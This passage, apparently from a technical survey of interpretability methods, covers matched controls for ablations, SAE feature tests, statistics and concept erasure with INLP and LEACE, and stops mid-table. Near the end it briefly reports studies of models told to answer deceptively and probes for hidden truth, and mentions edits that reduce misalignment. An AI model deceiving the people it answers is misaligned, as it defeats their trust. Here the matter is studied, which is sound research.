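$$E(Q) = \mathbb{E}_h\,\|QQ^\top h\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_h\,\|Q^\top h\|^2.$$

If the researcher scales the removal by a factor $\alpha$, so that $h' = h - \alpha\, QQ^\top h$, the edit has energy $\alpha^2 E(Q)$. There are then two ways to make a weak control as large as the tested removal, and Shao and colleagues used both.

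One is to keep the dimension fixed and raise the control's strength to

$$\alpha_{\text{control}} = \alpha_{\text{tested}} \sqrt{\frac{E(Q_{\text{tested}})}{E(Q_{\text{control}})}}.$$

In the invented case above, this gives a strength of 6.3. But a strength of 1 sets the control's coordinates to zero, and anything higher reverses their sign. At 6.3, a coordinate of 1 becomes −5.3, a value that may never have occurred in the network. This control may therefore cause more damage than an ordinary removal of the same energy would.

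The other way is to keep the strength at 1 and add directions until the energies match. The control is then still a true removal, but it removes a little from each of many directions instead of a lot from a few. Each method's control differs from the tested removal in one way, so it helps to run both. Some experiments instead build the control from the tested edit, by shuffling its coordinates or flipping its sign.

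A third option is to remove the top $k$ principal components. For states measured from their average, no other $k$-dimensional subspace holds more energy. If removing the tested subspace does more damage than removing these components, neither dimension nor energy can explain the difference. If it does less, the result is hard to interpret, because the top components may carry other information that the model relies on.

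### A subspace shared across tasks

Shao and colleagues applied these controls to a subspace that many tasks share. A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores intermediate results. It then generates its answer one token at a time, reusing those results. The researchers wanted to know whether different tasks rely on the same directions during generation.

They collected states from the generation stage, using 128 prompts for each task, on benchmarks such as school science, commonsense questions and arithmetic. They subtracted each task's average state, so that directions that only distinguish one task from another would not dominate, and pooled equal numbers of states from every task. They ran principal component analysis on the pool and kept enough of the resulting perpendicular directions to cover 95 percent of the variance. For each task, they computed the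 fraction of variance within this set that lay along each direction. They counted a direction as shared if it held at least 0.1 percent of this variance in each of eight tasks.

In layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, 2,989 of the 4,096 possible directions passed the variance cut, and 109 of those were shared. The other models had between 73 and 124 shared directions. When the researchers scrambled the data within each task, almost no shared directions remained.

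They then projected the shared subspace out of the state only during generation. This left prompt processing intact, so any damage must have arisen after the model read the question. They mainly measured forced-choice accuracy, which doesn't depend on the answer format.

At full strength in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two energy-matched controls gave the following accuracies, in percent. Both controls used directions from outside the shared set.

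| Task | Intact model | Shared subspace removed | Control with higher strength | Control with more directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 51.7 | 21.7 | 47.8 | 54.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.4 | 27.0 | 41.0 | 46.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2 | 27.2 | 45.4 | 48.0 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 54.9 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| AQuA | 17.7 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 16.5 |

On the first three tasks, removing the shared subspace brought accuracy close to chance, which is about 20 percent on CommonsenseQA and 25 percent on the other two. The controls lowered accuracy by at most 6.4 points. The researchers had to remove 1,843 additional directions to match the energy removed with the shared subspace, and accuracy still barely changed. So the loss of energy alone doesn't explain the harm on these tasks. The last two tasks provide little evidence, because the intact model already scored near or below chance.

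The comparison at strength 1 is the most informative. At 1.5, accuracy under the control with higher strength fell to 24.0 percent on CommonsenseQA, 28.8 on ARC-Challenge and 26.6 on OpenBookQA, about as low as with the shared subspace removed (21.0, 26.8 and 27.8). These similar scores don't show that the two are equally important, because removing the shared subspace had already brought accuracy to the floor at strength 1, while the control was reversing the sign of its coordinates by a growing amount. Accuracy under the other control stayed at 44.9 percent or higher on these three tasks, but that control used the same 2,705 directions at strengths of 1.25, 1.5 and 2, so it had probably run out of directions and no longer matched the energy.

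The experiment still doesn't separate the effect of being shared from the effect of having high variance. With 2,989 directions, the average share of variance is 0.033 percent, so every shared direction holds at least three times the average in every task. A control made of the top principal components would probably contain many of the same directions, so it wouldn't give an independent comparison. The experiment does show that the high-variance directions shared across tasks matter much more than an equal amount of energy elsewhere.

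Another objection is that the researchers found the subspace using the same tasks they tested it on. To address this, they left one task out when finding the subspace, then removed the subspace while the model did that task. Accuracy still fell, under both forced choice and free generation, while the matched controls stayed near the baseline. The damage therefore doesn't depend on fitting the subspace to the task being tested.

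The researchers also built a control by running the same selection procedure on states from the end of the prompt. With 48 directions from each source at layer 10, removing the generation-based subspace lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average over seven tasks. Removing the prompt-based subspace or a random one changed the average by at most 0.3 points. This seemed to rule out the possibility that the procedure, given any states, finds directions whose removal lowers accuracy.

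A second run with 16 directions makes that less certain. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 55.6 percent to 36.4 percent with the generation-based subspace and to 36.0 percent with the prompt-based one, while the random control gave 55.4 percent. Most of the other multiple-choice tasks showed similar damage from both. The two subspaces still differed on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, where the model writes its own answer. Accuracy there fell from 19.6 percent to 3.6 percent with the generation-based subspace, but only to 19.1 percent with the prompt-based one. It is unclear why 16 prompt-based directions did so much harm when 48 did none. The result weakens the claim that the subspace is specific to generation more than it weakens the claim that the model depends on it.

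Shao and colleagues also checked what the model lacked after the removal. On AQuA questions that the model had answered correctly before the removal but not after it, they put back a shared component from a clean run. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the question's own component restored 127 of 169 correct answers, and a component from another question restored 133. The correct answers therefore seem to have depended more on an ordinary value in the subspace than on information about the particular question. Setting the coordinates to their average instead of zero would be a useful further test. But the pattern varied with depth. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the question's own component restored all 122 answers, while a component from another question restored only 30.

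### Matching features

To test an SAE feature, a researcher usually subtracts it and compares the damage with that from removing random features from the same dictionary. Testing the dictionary as a whole would require a random dictionary. An unmatched random feature is a poor control because features differ greatly in how often and how strongly they fire. If the tested feature fires on 1 percent of tokens and the control on 0.01 percent, removing the tested feature edits 100 times as many tokens. Matching on firing rate rules out the number of edited tokens as the cause of the difference in damage, and matching on strength rules out the possibility that any edit of that size would do the same damage. The test of nine in-context-learning features described earlier used controls matched on both. Researchers also match on firing rate when they compare groups of features, such as those that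 recur across training runs and those that don't.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used features whose content is unusually easy to state. A single-token feature responds to one vocabulary item and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". For the ablation tests, the researchers selected features whose decoder direction was close to the embedding of one token, the vector that represents that token at the model's input. The cosine between the two had to exceed 0.2, and the gap between it and the cosine with the next-closest token had to be in the top 1 percent for that layer.

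They subtracted each single-token feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, and recorded the change in the logit of the feature's own token at those positions. The controls were other features of the same SAE whose average strength when active was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. They ran the comparison for every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE family (SAEs trained with the same general recipe). In 178 of the 208 layers, subtracting the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than subtracting the controls did.

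| Model and SAE family | Significant layers | Median change in logit | Features whose token roughly keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
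| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

The effect is consistent but usually tiny. A logit change of −0.0024 lowers the odds of the token by about 0.25%. The average effect was larger in later layers, reaching −0.262 in the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, compared with −0.020 in the first. With tens to hundreds of features in most layers, a test can detect a very small shift, so the number of significant layers doesn't measure how much the model relies on these features.

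It's also unclear whether a lower logit counts as damage. When a feature fires on the word "Manhattan", the logits at that position predict the next word, which is seldom "Manhattan" again. Lowering the probability of a wrong token could improve the model's prediction. The experiment is good evidence that the features influence the logit of their token, but showing that the model does worse without them would require a measure such as next-token loss.

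The strength-matched controls had almost no effect, with a median change in logit between zero and −0.0012 in all seven combinations. Single-token features also did more damage than controls when Cho and colleagues looked only at the quarter of features with the weakest activations, so high activation alone doesn't explain the difference. But matching on average strength doesn't guarantee that a control is active where the tested feature fires, and subtracting an inactive control changes nothing.

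Another concern is that the researchers selected the features for their geometry. Any edit along a token's embedding might affect that token's logit, whether or not the SAE feature means anything. To test this, Cho and colleagues looked for controls whose decoder directions matched the feature's cosine with the token's embedding to within 0.02, but they found few. For the GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the median single-token feature had at most two candidates among about 16,000 features, and for the four Llama-3.1-8B layers they examined, the median feature had none.

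Across five layers of Gemma-2-2B, they compared 315 closely matched controls with 590 single-token features. The median change was +0.00004 for the controls and −0.0032 for the single-token features. The difference was significant in four of the five layers, and the exception had only 11 matched controls. Geometry alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the effect. The controls' near-zero median is a little surprising, because Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output. A control with the same cosine and an edit of the same length should therefore directly change the token's logit by a similar amount. Perhaps many of these controls fired weakly or not at all at the tested positions.

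Where close matches were missing, the researchers used the five nearest features as controls. Single-token features did significantly more damage than the controls in eight of nine layers across the two models. But at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average change was −1.908 for single-token features and −1.318 for the controls. The controls did more than two thirds as much damage even though they were much less aligned with the token's embedding, by a median of 0.51 in cosine across the Llama layers. Exactly matched controls might have narrowed the gap further, so it is unclear how much of the effect in Llama is due to geometry.

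### The same kind of feature under different SAEs

Cho and colleagues found that SAE families differed sharply when they measured the token's rank instead of its logit. Right after the removal, they applied the model's final scoring step to the edited state and ranked the feature's token among all tokens. They counted the token as recovered if its average rank stayed within twice its original value, with some leeway near the top. By this measure, the token recovered for 96 to 98 percent of LlamaScope features, but for only 62 to 71 percent of GemmaScope features on the two Gemma 2 models. GemmaScope on Gemma-3-1B was an exception, at 91 percent.

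"Recovery" is a slightly misleading name for this measure, because the reading comes from the same layer as the removal, before later layers could repair anything. If a token keeps its rank, the rest of the state still points towards it, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Cho and colleagues therefore describe LlamaScope features as locally redundant.

But the table above shows that the features in Llama-3.1-8B, which look the most redundant by rank, also had by far the largest effect on the token's final logit. Both can be true if the token's logit starts well above the others, or if the next-highest logits fall by about as much. A claim that features are necessary under one SAE family and redundant under another therefore needs to specify the measure.

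The cause of the split is also uncertain. The LlamaScope SAEs in these tests came from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the GemmaScope SAEs came from Gemma models, so the two families differ in base model. Cho and colleagues point out that they also differ in training data, dictionary size, training recipe and later conversions of the SAE.

To narrow this down, they compared features for the same token in SAEs of the same model that differed in their activation function, the rule that decides which features are active. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token across a batch, and JumpReLU keeps every feature above its own threshold. In 627 matched pairs, ablating BatchTopK features worsened the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for GemmaScope's JumpReLU features. Their recovery rates, 67.5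 and 65.6 percent, did not differ significantly.

When the researchers compared 142 pairs from TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of equal size at a single layer, the order reversed, with an average of 200 places for TopK and 311 for JumpReLU. So the activation function alone can't explain the differences between families. The limit on how many features can be active at once also matters. For TopK SAEs at that layer, the mean change in logit shrank from −0.152 with a limit of 25 to −0.036 with a limit of 100. This would be expected if a higher limit lets several features contribute to the same effect, making each less necessary. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend.

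These differences also make it harder to choose a fair control from another SAE. If ablating a feature does more damage than ablating a similar feature from a different SAE, this may be because of how the second SAE divides the information among its features. Controls from the same SAE avoid this problem, but the result then applies only to that SAE's division of the state.

### Reading the damage at the tested feature's own token

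Even with a well-matched control, the comparison can favor the tested feature if the researcher measures damage where only that feature is likely to have an effect. Suppose one feature promotes "cold" and another promotes "river" equally strongly. If the researcher removes each in turn and measures only the logit of "cold", the first will look important and the second inert. Measuring only the logit of "river" would give the opposite result.

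A short calculation shows how large this bias can be. Write $u_t$ for the vector the model uses to score token $t$. If we ignore normalisation and later layers, removing a feature with strength $z$ and direction $d$ changes that token's logit by

$$-z\,(d \cdot u_t).$$

Suppose features have random directions in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so that each feature's values of $d \cdot u_t$ follow a bell curve around zero. The largest of a feature's 50,000 values will typically be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. If we measure the tested feature at the token where its value is largest, and a control feature at the same token, the control's value will typically be only 0.67 standard deviations from zero. The tested feature therefore appears about six times as influential, although both directions are random.

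A test in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) has this problem. Liu and Deng scored each SAE feature by multiplying its decoder direction with the model's output vectors, without running the model on any text. They called a feature semantic if the tokens it promoted most were similar in spelling and in embedding, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. They took up to 100 such features from each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removed them one at a time, and recorded how far the logit of each feature's most promoted token moved.

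Each control was a non-semantic feature from the same layer as the semantic feature it was paired with. It had to be active at the same position of the same prompt, and its decoder direction had to match in length to within 5 percent. The median change in logit was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features, depending on the layer, and between 0.02 and 0.12 for the controls. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs.

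The ratios range from about 11 to more than 200, well above the sixfold difference expected from random directions. But the definition of a semantic feature already favours directions whose effect is concentrated on a few tokens, and the control had to fall outside that definition. The test therefore confirms that the decoder direction predicts which token a feature affects, but it is much weaker evidence that semantic features matter more to the model than other features.

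The controls were also likely to receive smaller edits. Liu and Deng tested each semantic feature on the prompt where it was most active, but only required the control to be active there. They matched the length of the decoder direction but not the strength of the activation, and the length of the edit is the product of the two. If the tested feature had a strength of 50 and the control a strength of 5, the tested feature's edit would be ten times as long.

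Liu and Deng also computed the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, which is fairer to both features because it counts effects on every token. The median for each layer ranged from 0.016 to 0.38 for semantic features and from 0.0001 to 0.005 for controls, so the choice of token doesn't explain the whole difference. But the edits weren't matched in strength, which could still explain a lot of it. For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's length, so an edit five times as long would produce a divergence about 25 times as large.

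Another solution is to measure the effect of removing each feature on both features' tokens, meaning the token each one promotes most. In the example above, the researcher would record what each removal does to "cold" and to "river". If each removal affects only that feature's own token, the features have different specific effects, and neither is more important by this measure. Cho and colleagues' strength-matched controls also needed this comparison, because the researchers measured their effects only at the tested feature's token. Their cosine-matched controls were fairer in this respect, because those features pointed towards that token as much as the tested feature did.

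### How many controls, and how many tests?

When the control is the removal of a randomly chosen part, the damage can vary widely with which part is drawn. Suppose removing the tested part adds 0.40 nats to the loss, while removing each of three random parts adds 0.02, 0.15 and 0.57. The tested part looks 20 times as important as a random part if only the first draw is used, but less important than a random part if only the third is used.

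Even the energy in a random subspace varies between draws. For a single state, the fraction of its energy in the subspace has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2k}/d$ when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. With 10 dimensions out of 1,000, the fraction averages 1 percent with a standard deviation of about 0.45 percentage points, so one draw often removes twice as much energy as another.

The remedy is to draw many controls and see where the tested part falls among them. If $B$ controls include $b$ that do at least as much damage as the tested part, then

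$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

is the usual estimate of how likely such a result would be if the tested part were just another draw. With a single control, $p$ can't be lower than 0.5. With 19 controls the minimum is 0.05, and with 999 it is 0.001. When Shao and colleagues tested whether their shared directions could have arisen by chance, they used 2,000 random permutations, none of which matched the observed count. The result was the lowest possible value for that number, $p = 0.0005$.

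Testing one random subspace on more prompts doesn't show how much the result would vary between random subspaces. Nadaf drew only one, which gave a misalignment rate 0.993 times the unedited model's, with a 95 percent interval of 0.924 to 1.070. That interval reflects only variation between prompts, so it shows how precisely the experiment measured the effect of that one subspace.

Several answers to the same prompt are not independent, so Nadaf grouped related prompts and used the groups as the unit of analysis. This choice can change a conclusion. In a related experiment, Nadaf restricted which directions in the weights fine-tuning could change. The estimated reduction in misalignment had $p = 0.033$ with individual prompts as the unit, but $p = 0.052$ with groups.

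Another problem arises when researchers test many layers or features. With 208 tests at the 5 percent level, about 10 would come out significant by chance even if no feature had any effect beyond the controls'. Cho and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest position $i$ at which

$$p_{(i)} \leq 0.05 \times \frac{i}{208}.$$

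All results up to that position count as significant. With 178 such results, the cutoff was about 0.043. Layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK had a p-value of 0.047, which would have been significant as a single test but was not after the correction. Under suitable assumptions about how the tests are related, the correction keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results to at most 5 percent, or about nine layers out of 178. It can't fix a poor control. If the controls are inactive where the tested features fire, the resulting differences will still count as significant.

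### Showing that there is no difference

A high p-value isn't enough to conclude that a removal does no more damage than its control, because too little data can also produce one. Huang's test of word-copying heads, for example, found 0.139 nats of excess damage with $p = 0.078$. This result is inconclusive, so it isn't evidence that the heads were no more important than random ones.

An equivalence test checks whether two removals do nearly the same damage. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference in damage that would be too small to matter, then computes an interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.05 nats in either direction. If the 90 percent interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04, the two removals are equivalent for this purpose at the usual 5 percent level. If it runs from −0.10 to 0.12, the result is inconclusive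 about whether there is a meaningful difference, even though the interval is centered near zero.

One of Nadaf's edits to remove misalignment after training, for example, was supposed to reduce broad misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to depict a bad author. The standardised difference between the two effects was −0.23, with an interval that included zero. When Nadaf grouped the prompts, the estimate was −0.30 and the interval extended beyond the margin fixed in advance. The experiment also couldn't reliably detect differences as small as that margin. Nadaf therefore reports only a failure to find a difference, not that the two effects are equal.

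The margin should depend on the question. For a feature that fires on 0.2 percent of tokens, a margin of 0.05 nats averaged over all tokens would allow 25 nats of damage per active token, so one would instead set a margin for the average over active tokens only.

### Matching too closely

A control that matches the tested part too closely can contain the same content. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model needs a feature for French, and chooses a control feature that fires on the same tokens with the same strength. The best match may well be another feature for French. Removing either would then do the same damage, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the damage has nothing to do with French.

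This can happen with single-token features. Cho and colleagues found so few controls with the same alignment because, at these levels of alignment, almost every feature was itself a single-token feature. A perfect geometric match would often be a second feature for the same token. The comparison alone therefore can't show whether the nearest controls had a large effect at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B because any edit in roughly that direction does damage, or because those controls also carried some of the token's identity.

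Energy matching can cause a similar problem. If the information under test occupies most of the high-variance directions, a control of equal dimension and energy must include some of them. Drawing the control from directions outside the tested subspace, as Shao and colleagues did, reduces the overlap, but those directions may also contain the same information.

Whether the shared content is a flaw depends on the claim. A second French feature is the right control for testing whether the model needs this particular French feature more than any other. But if the claim is that the model needs information about French, the control should hold as little of that information as possible. A researcher can check this before the ablation by training a probe to tell French from English text using the control's activations. If the probe succeeds, equal damage gives no reason to think that the model can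 do without French.

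## Does removing a direction remove the information it carries?

To test whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers often train a linear probe for it, project out the probe's direction, and check whether the model performs worse. The projection removes one way of reading the information but may leave others. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a state that holds a binary variable $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first coordinate, projecting that coordinate out leaves $(0, y)$. The probe then fails, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second coordinate without error. The model fails at its task if later layers use the first coordinate, and its performance doesn't change if they use the second. The state still holds $y$ in both cases, so neither result shows what the model would do without $y$.

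The refit check tests whether a probe can still recover the information after a direction is removed. The researcher trains a new probe on the edited states and tests it on edited states that it hasn't seen. Scoring the old, frozen probe isn't enough, because a different probe might still recover the information when the old one fails. A partial removal erases nothing, because if the edit halves a coordinate, the new probe can double its weight on it.

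### Removing directions until no probe succeeds

One response is to keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the states.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier reads, so that it gives the same answer for every state.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and project out its directions too.
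4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which grammatical information affects word prediction in BERT, a language model that uses the context on both sides of a word. They erased a property from BERT's final states, ran the prediction step on what was left, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. As a second control, they attached the correct label (such as "verb") to each erased state and retrained the output step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage.

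Erasing coarse part-of-speech labels reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while erasing random directions reduced it to 89.7 percent. A probe could tell with 85.1 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3 percent for guessing the most common answer, but erasing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2 percent, slightly above the original 94.0. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

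INLP can remove far too much. To erase dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from states with 768 dimensions. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, they needed 779 projections. That many random directions span all 768 dimensions, so the random control can delete everything.

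### Erasing a property with few directions

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a property is linearly unreadable if and only if the average state is the same for every value of the property. When the averages match, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, including the one researchers normally use to train probes.

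One half of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class average, and variation in the outputs around that value can't lower the average of a convex loss. The predictor therefore does no better than it would if every state were replaced with its class average. If the class averages are all equal, the predictor would then get the same input for every class, so it can't beat a constant guess.

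Deleting one direction is enough to erase a binary property, as long as it is the direction of the difference between the two class averages. A probe often finds a different direction. Erasing a property with $K$ values requires deleting at most $K-1$ directions. For part-of-speech labels in BERT, Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removed 360 and still left the labels readable above chance.

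Mean Projection applies this idea by projecting out the differences between class averages. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one such projection protected gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, with less disturbance to the other relations between words. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also makes the smallest possible change on average:

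$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the centred states so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the directions in which the rescaled class averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

A small example shows how the methods differ. Let $y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $n$ be independent noise spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4. The state is $(y + n,\ n)$. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers $y$ exactly.

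| Edit | What it leaves | Can a fresh probe read $y$? | Removed energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the probe's direction | $(n + y/2,\ n + y/2)$ | Yes, from the sign | 0.50 |
| Mean Projection | $(0,\ n)$ | No | 1.05 |
| LEACE | $(n,\ n)$ | No | 1.00 |

Projecting out the probe's direction makes the original probe output zero, but each coordinate now contains half of $y$. Mean Projection erases $y$, but it also deletes the noise in the first coordinate, which the model may have needed. LEACE uses the second coordinate to work out how much of the first is noise and removes only $y$.

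Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared all three methods on BERT, whose word-prediction accuracy was 94.1 percent before any removal:

| Property erased | INLP | Random control for INLP | Mean Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

Random controls for Mean Projection and LEACE kept accuracy at 93.7 percent or higher. For dependency labels, the estimated damage is 85 points under INLP but 15 or 7 points under the other methods, so most of the INLP figure came from collateral damage. The label control supports this, since supplying the correct dependency labels brought accuracy to about 97 percent after Mean Projection or LEACE but only to 87 percent after INLP. BERT seems to use all three properties, though much less than the INLP results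 suggest.

Even a complete erasure removes information only at the point in the network where it is applied. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a faster recovery, in which a measure of an object's spatial extent was nearly as readable as before within one attention sublayer of being erased with LEACE. That experiment doesn't show whether the network recomputed the same representation or formed a different one.

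To keep a property from returning, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, fitting each erasure to the states left by the earlier ones. Erasing part of speech raised the loss of the language model LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the estimate of how much the model relies on part of speech again depends heavily on the method.

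### Refitting the probe in small networks

Jiang tested what happens to conclusions about necessity when one adds the refit check. The networks had to keep track of a changing quantity:

- In Parity, the network reads zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- In S3, each token is one of two ways to rearrange three objects, and the network reports which of the six possible arrangements results.
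- In Dyck-2, it reads two types of brackets and reports the nesting depth, from 0 to 10.

Jiang trained 60 networks, using four random seeds for each of the 15 combinations of task and architecture. The architectures were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running state forward instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Each network had four layers and 128 dimensions.

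Removing one probe direction rarely made the variable harder to read. In 58 of the 60 networks, a probe refitted after the removal had an accuracy within 0.02 of the original. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 on Dyck-2 in the transformer's first layer and went from 0.987 to 0.988 on Parity in Mamba's last layer. But the same removal lowered the networks' task accuracy by nearly a third on Dyck-2, and by between 0 and 4.9 percent on Parity and S3. The usual interpretation would be that only the Dyck-2 networks used the variable.

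Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions, one at a time, at the first layer where the variable was readable. The drop in accuracy is relative to what the network had to lose:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy after removal}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

In nine of the ten combinations for Parity and S3, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98. The tenth, Mamba on Parity, had an average drop of 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.40 across seeds. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension caused drops of at most 0.039. Variables that had looked irrelevant in the single-direction test therefore looked essential in this one. The contrast may be less sharp than this, because in a separate comparison in the same paper, removing a single direction caused drops on Parity of 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer.

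Some of the large drops don't meet Jiang's standard. With LSTM on Parity, a fresh probe was still right 85.9 percent of the time after 100 directions were removed, so the relative drop of 0.965 doesn't show the effect of making parity unreadable. The best evidence comes from Mamba-2, where fresh probes fell to 51.7 percent on Parity and 18.4 percent on S3, close to the chance levels of 50 and 16.7 percent. The relative drops were 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.00 and 0.02 for random subspaces.

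Even there, INLP removed far more than necessary. Parity is binary, so by the LEACE theorem removing one well-chosen direction would have made it linearly unreadable, but INLP removed an average of 66 directions in Mamba-2. The random subspaces had the same number of directions, but removing them may not have removed the same amount of energy. Jiang did use energy-matched controls for the single directions, and those controls did almost no damage. Repeating this experiment with LEACE, which greatly reduced the damage in BERT, would show how much of the drop comes from the loss of parity itself.

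On Dyck-2, INLP reached the limit of 100 directions in every architecture. The state has only 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random directions caused drops of 0.31 to 0.64, so a comparison at 32 directions is more informative. Removing 32 INLP directions caused a drop of 0.83 for the transformer and drops of 0.56 and 0.67 for the two Mamba versions, while removing 32 random directions caused drops below 0.04. The evidence is weaker for LSTM and GRU, where the random controls caused drops of 0.28 and 0.14.

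Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and let INLP remove up to 256 directions. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. On Parity, the average drops were 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random subspaces. On Dyck-2, however, removing random subspaces from Pythia caused a drop of 0.42. Jiang treats the INLP drops as lower bounds on the drop that complete erasure would cause. That is plausible if complete erasure means removing more directions with INLP, but complete erasure by LEACE could cause a smaller drop.

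### Language after its subspace is gone

Refitted probes also recover in larger models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) examined subspaces that are supposed to hold the language of a text, using the same mathematics problems in eleven languages and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. One method built a subspace from the differences between the languages' average states, and another applied principal component analysis to the differences between translations of each problem.

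Fully projecting out a ten-dimensional subspace based on the averages reduced a frozen probe's accuracy at identifying the language to between 24 and 36 percent in three of the models. In the fourth, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was still 94.6 percent. Retrained probes scored at least 99.7 percent in every model and at every layer, rank and strength tested. Removing the ten strongest principal components, which were found without language labels, had a similar effect on the frozen probe, so its drop in accuracy wasn't specific to language.

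This can be consistent with the LEACE theorem. Ten directions are enough to hold every difference between eleven averages, but Punglia and colleagues estimated the subspaces on one collection of problems and trained the probes on another. Making the averages equal on the first collection doesn't guarantee that they are equal on the second, and small remaining differences may be enough for a probe. A refit check on the text used for the ablation is therefore safer than relying on how a subspace was built.

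The edits could still change the model's behavior. The edit that most improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy raised it from 62.8 to 65.8 percent, but lowered the share of answers in the requested language from 99.8 to 80.6 percent. Answers that were both correct and in the requested language became less common. Editing a subspace can therefore change a model's output language even when the subspace holds only part of the readable information about language.

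### Needing a direction and needing a variable

Jiang concludes that if a refitted probe still succeeds after a single direction is ablated, the ablation can't support a claim about necessity, whether or not the model gets worse. One can object that the probe is newly trained on labels, while the rest of the network is fixed and may not use the information the probe finds. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) make a related point about fine-tuning. Explaining an existing model requires knowing whether it already uses a property, not whether further training could make it do so.

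A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, as seems to have been the case for phrase boundaries at BERT's final layer. The information can also be left over from the prompt. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe for the true bit, trained only on ally prompts, ranked the rival prompts almost perfectly backwards. The true bit and the required answer are identical on ally prompts, so the training data couldn't determine which one the probe learned to read. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt recovered the true bit perfectly, but Jayabahu notes that it may just read a retained copy of the prompt, and doesn't claim that the model uses what the probe finds.

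Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the gap between reading and use directly. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false, and took a probe direction for truth at layer 20. They then ranked SAE features in several ways and subtracted 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
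|---|---|---|
| Directions closest to the probe's | 6.1% | 0.164 |
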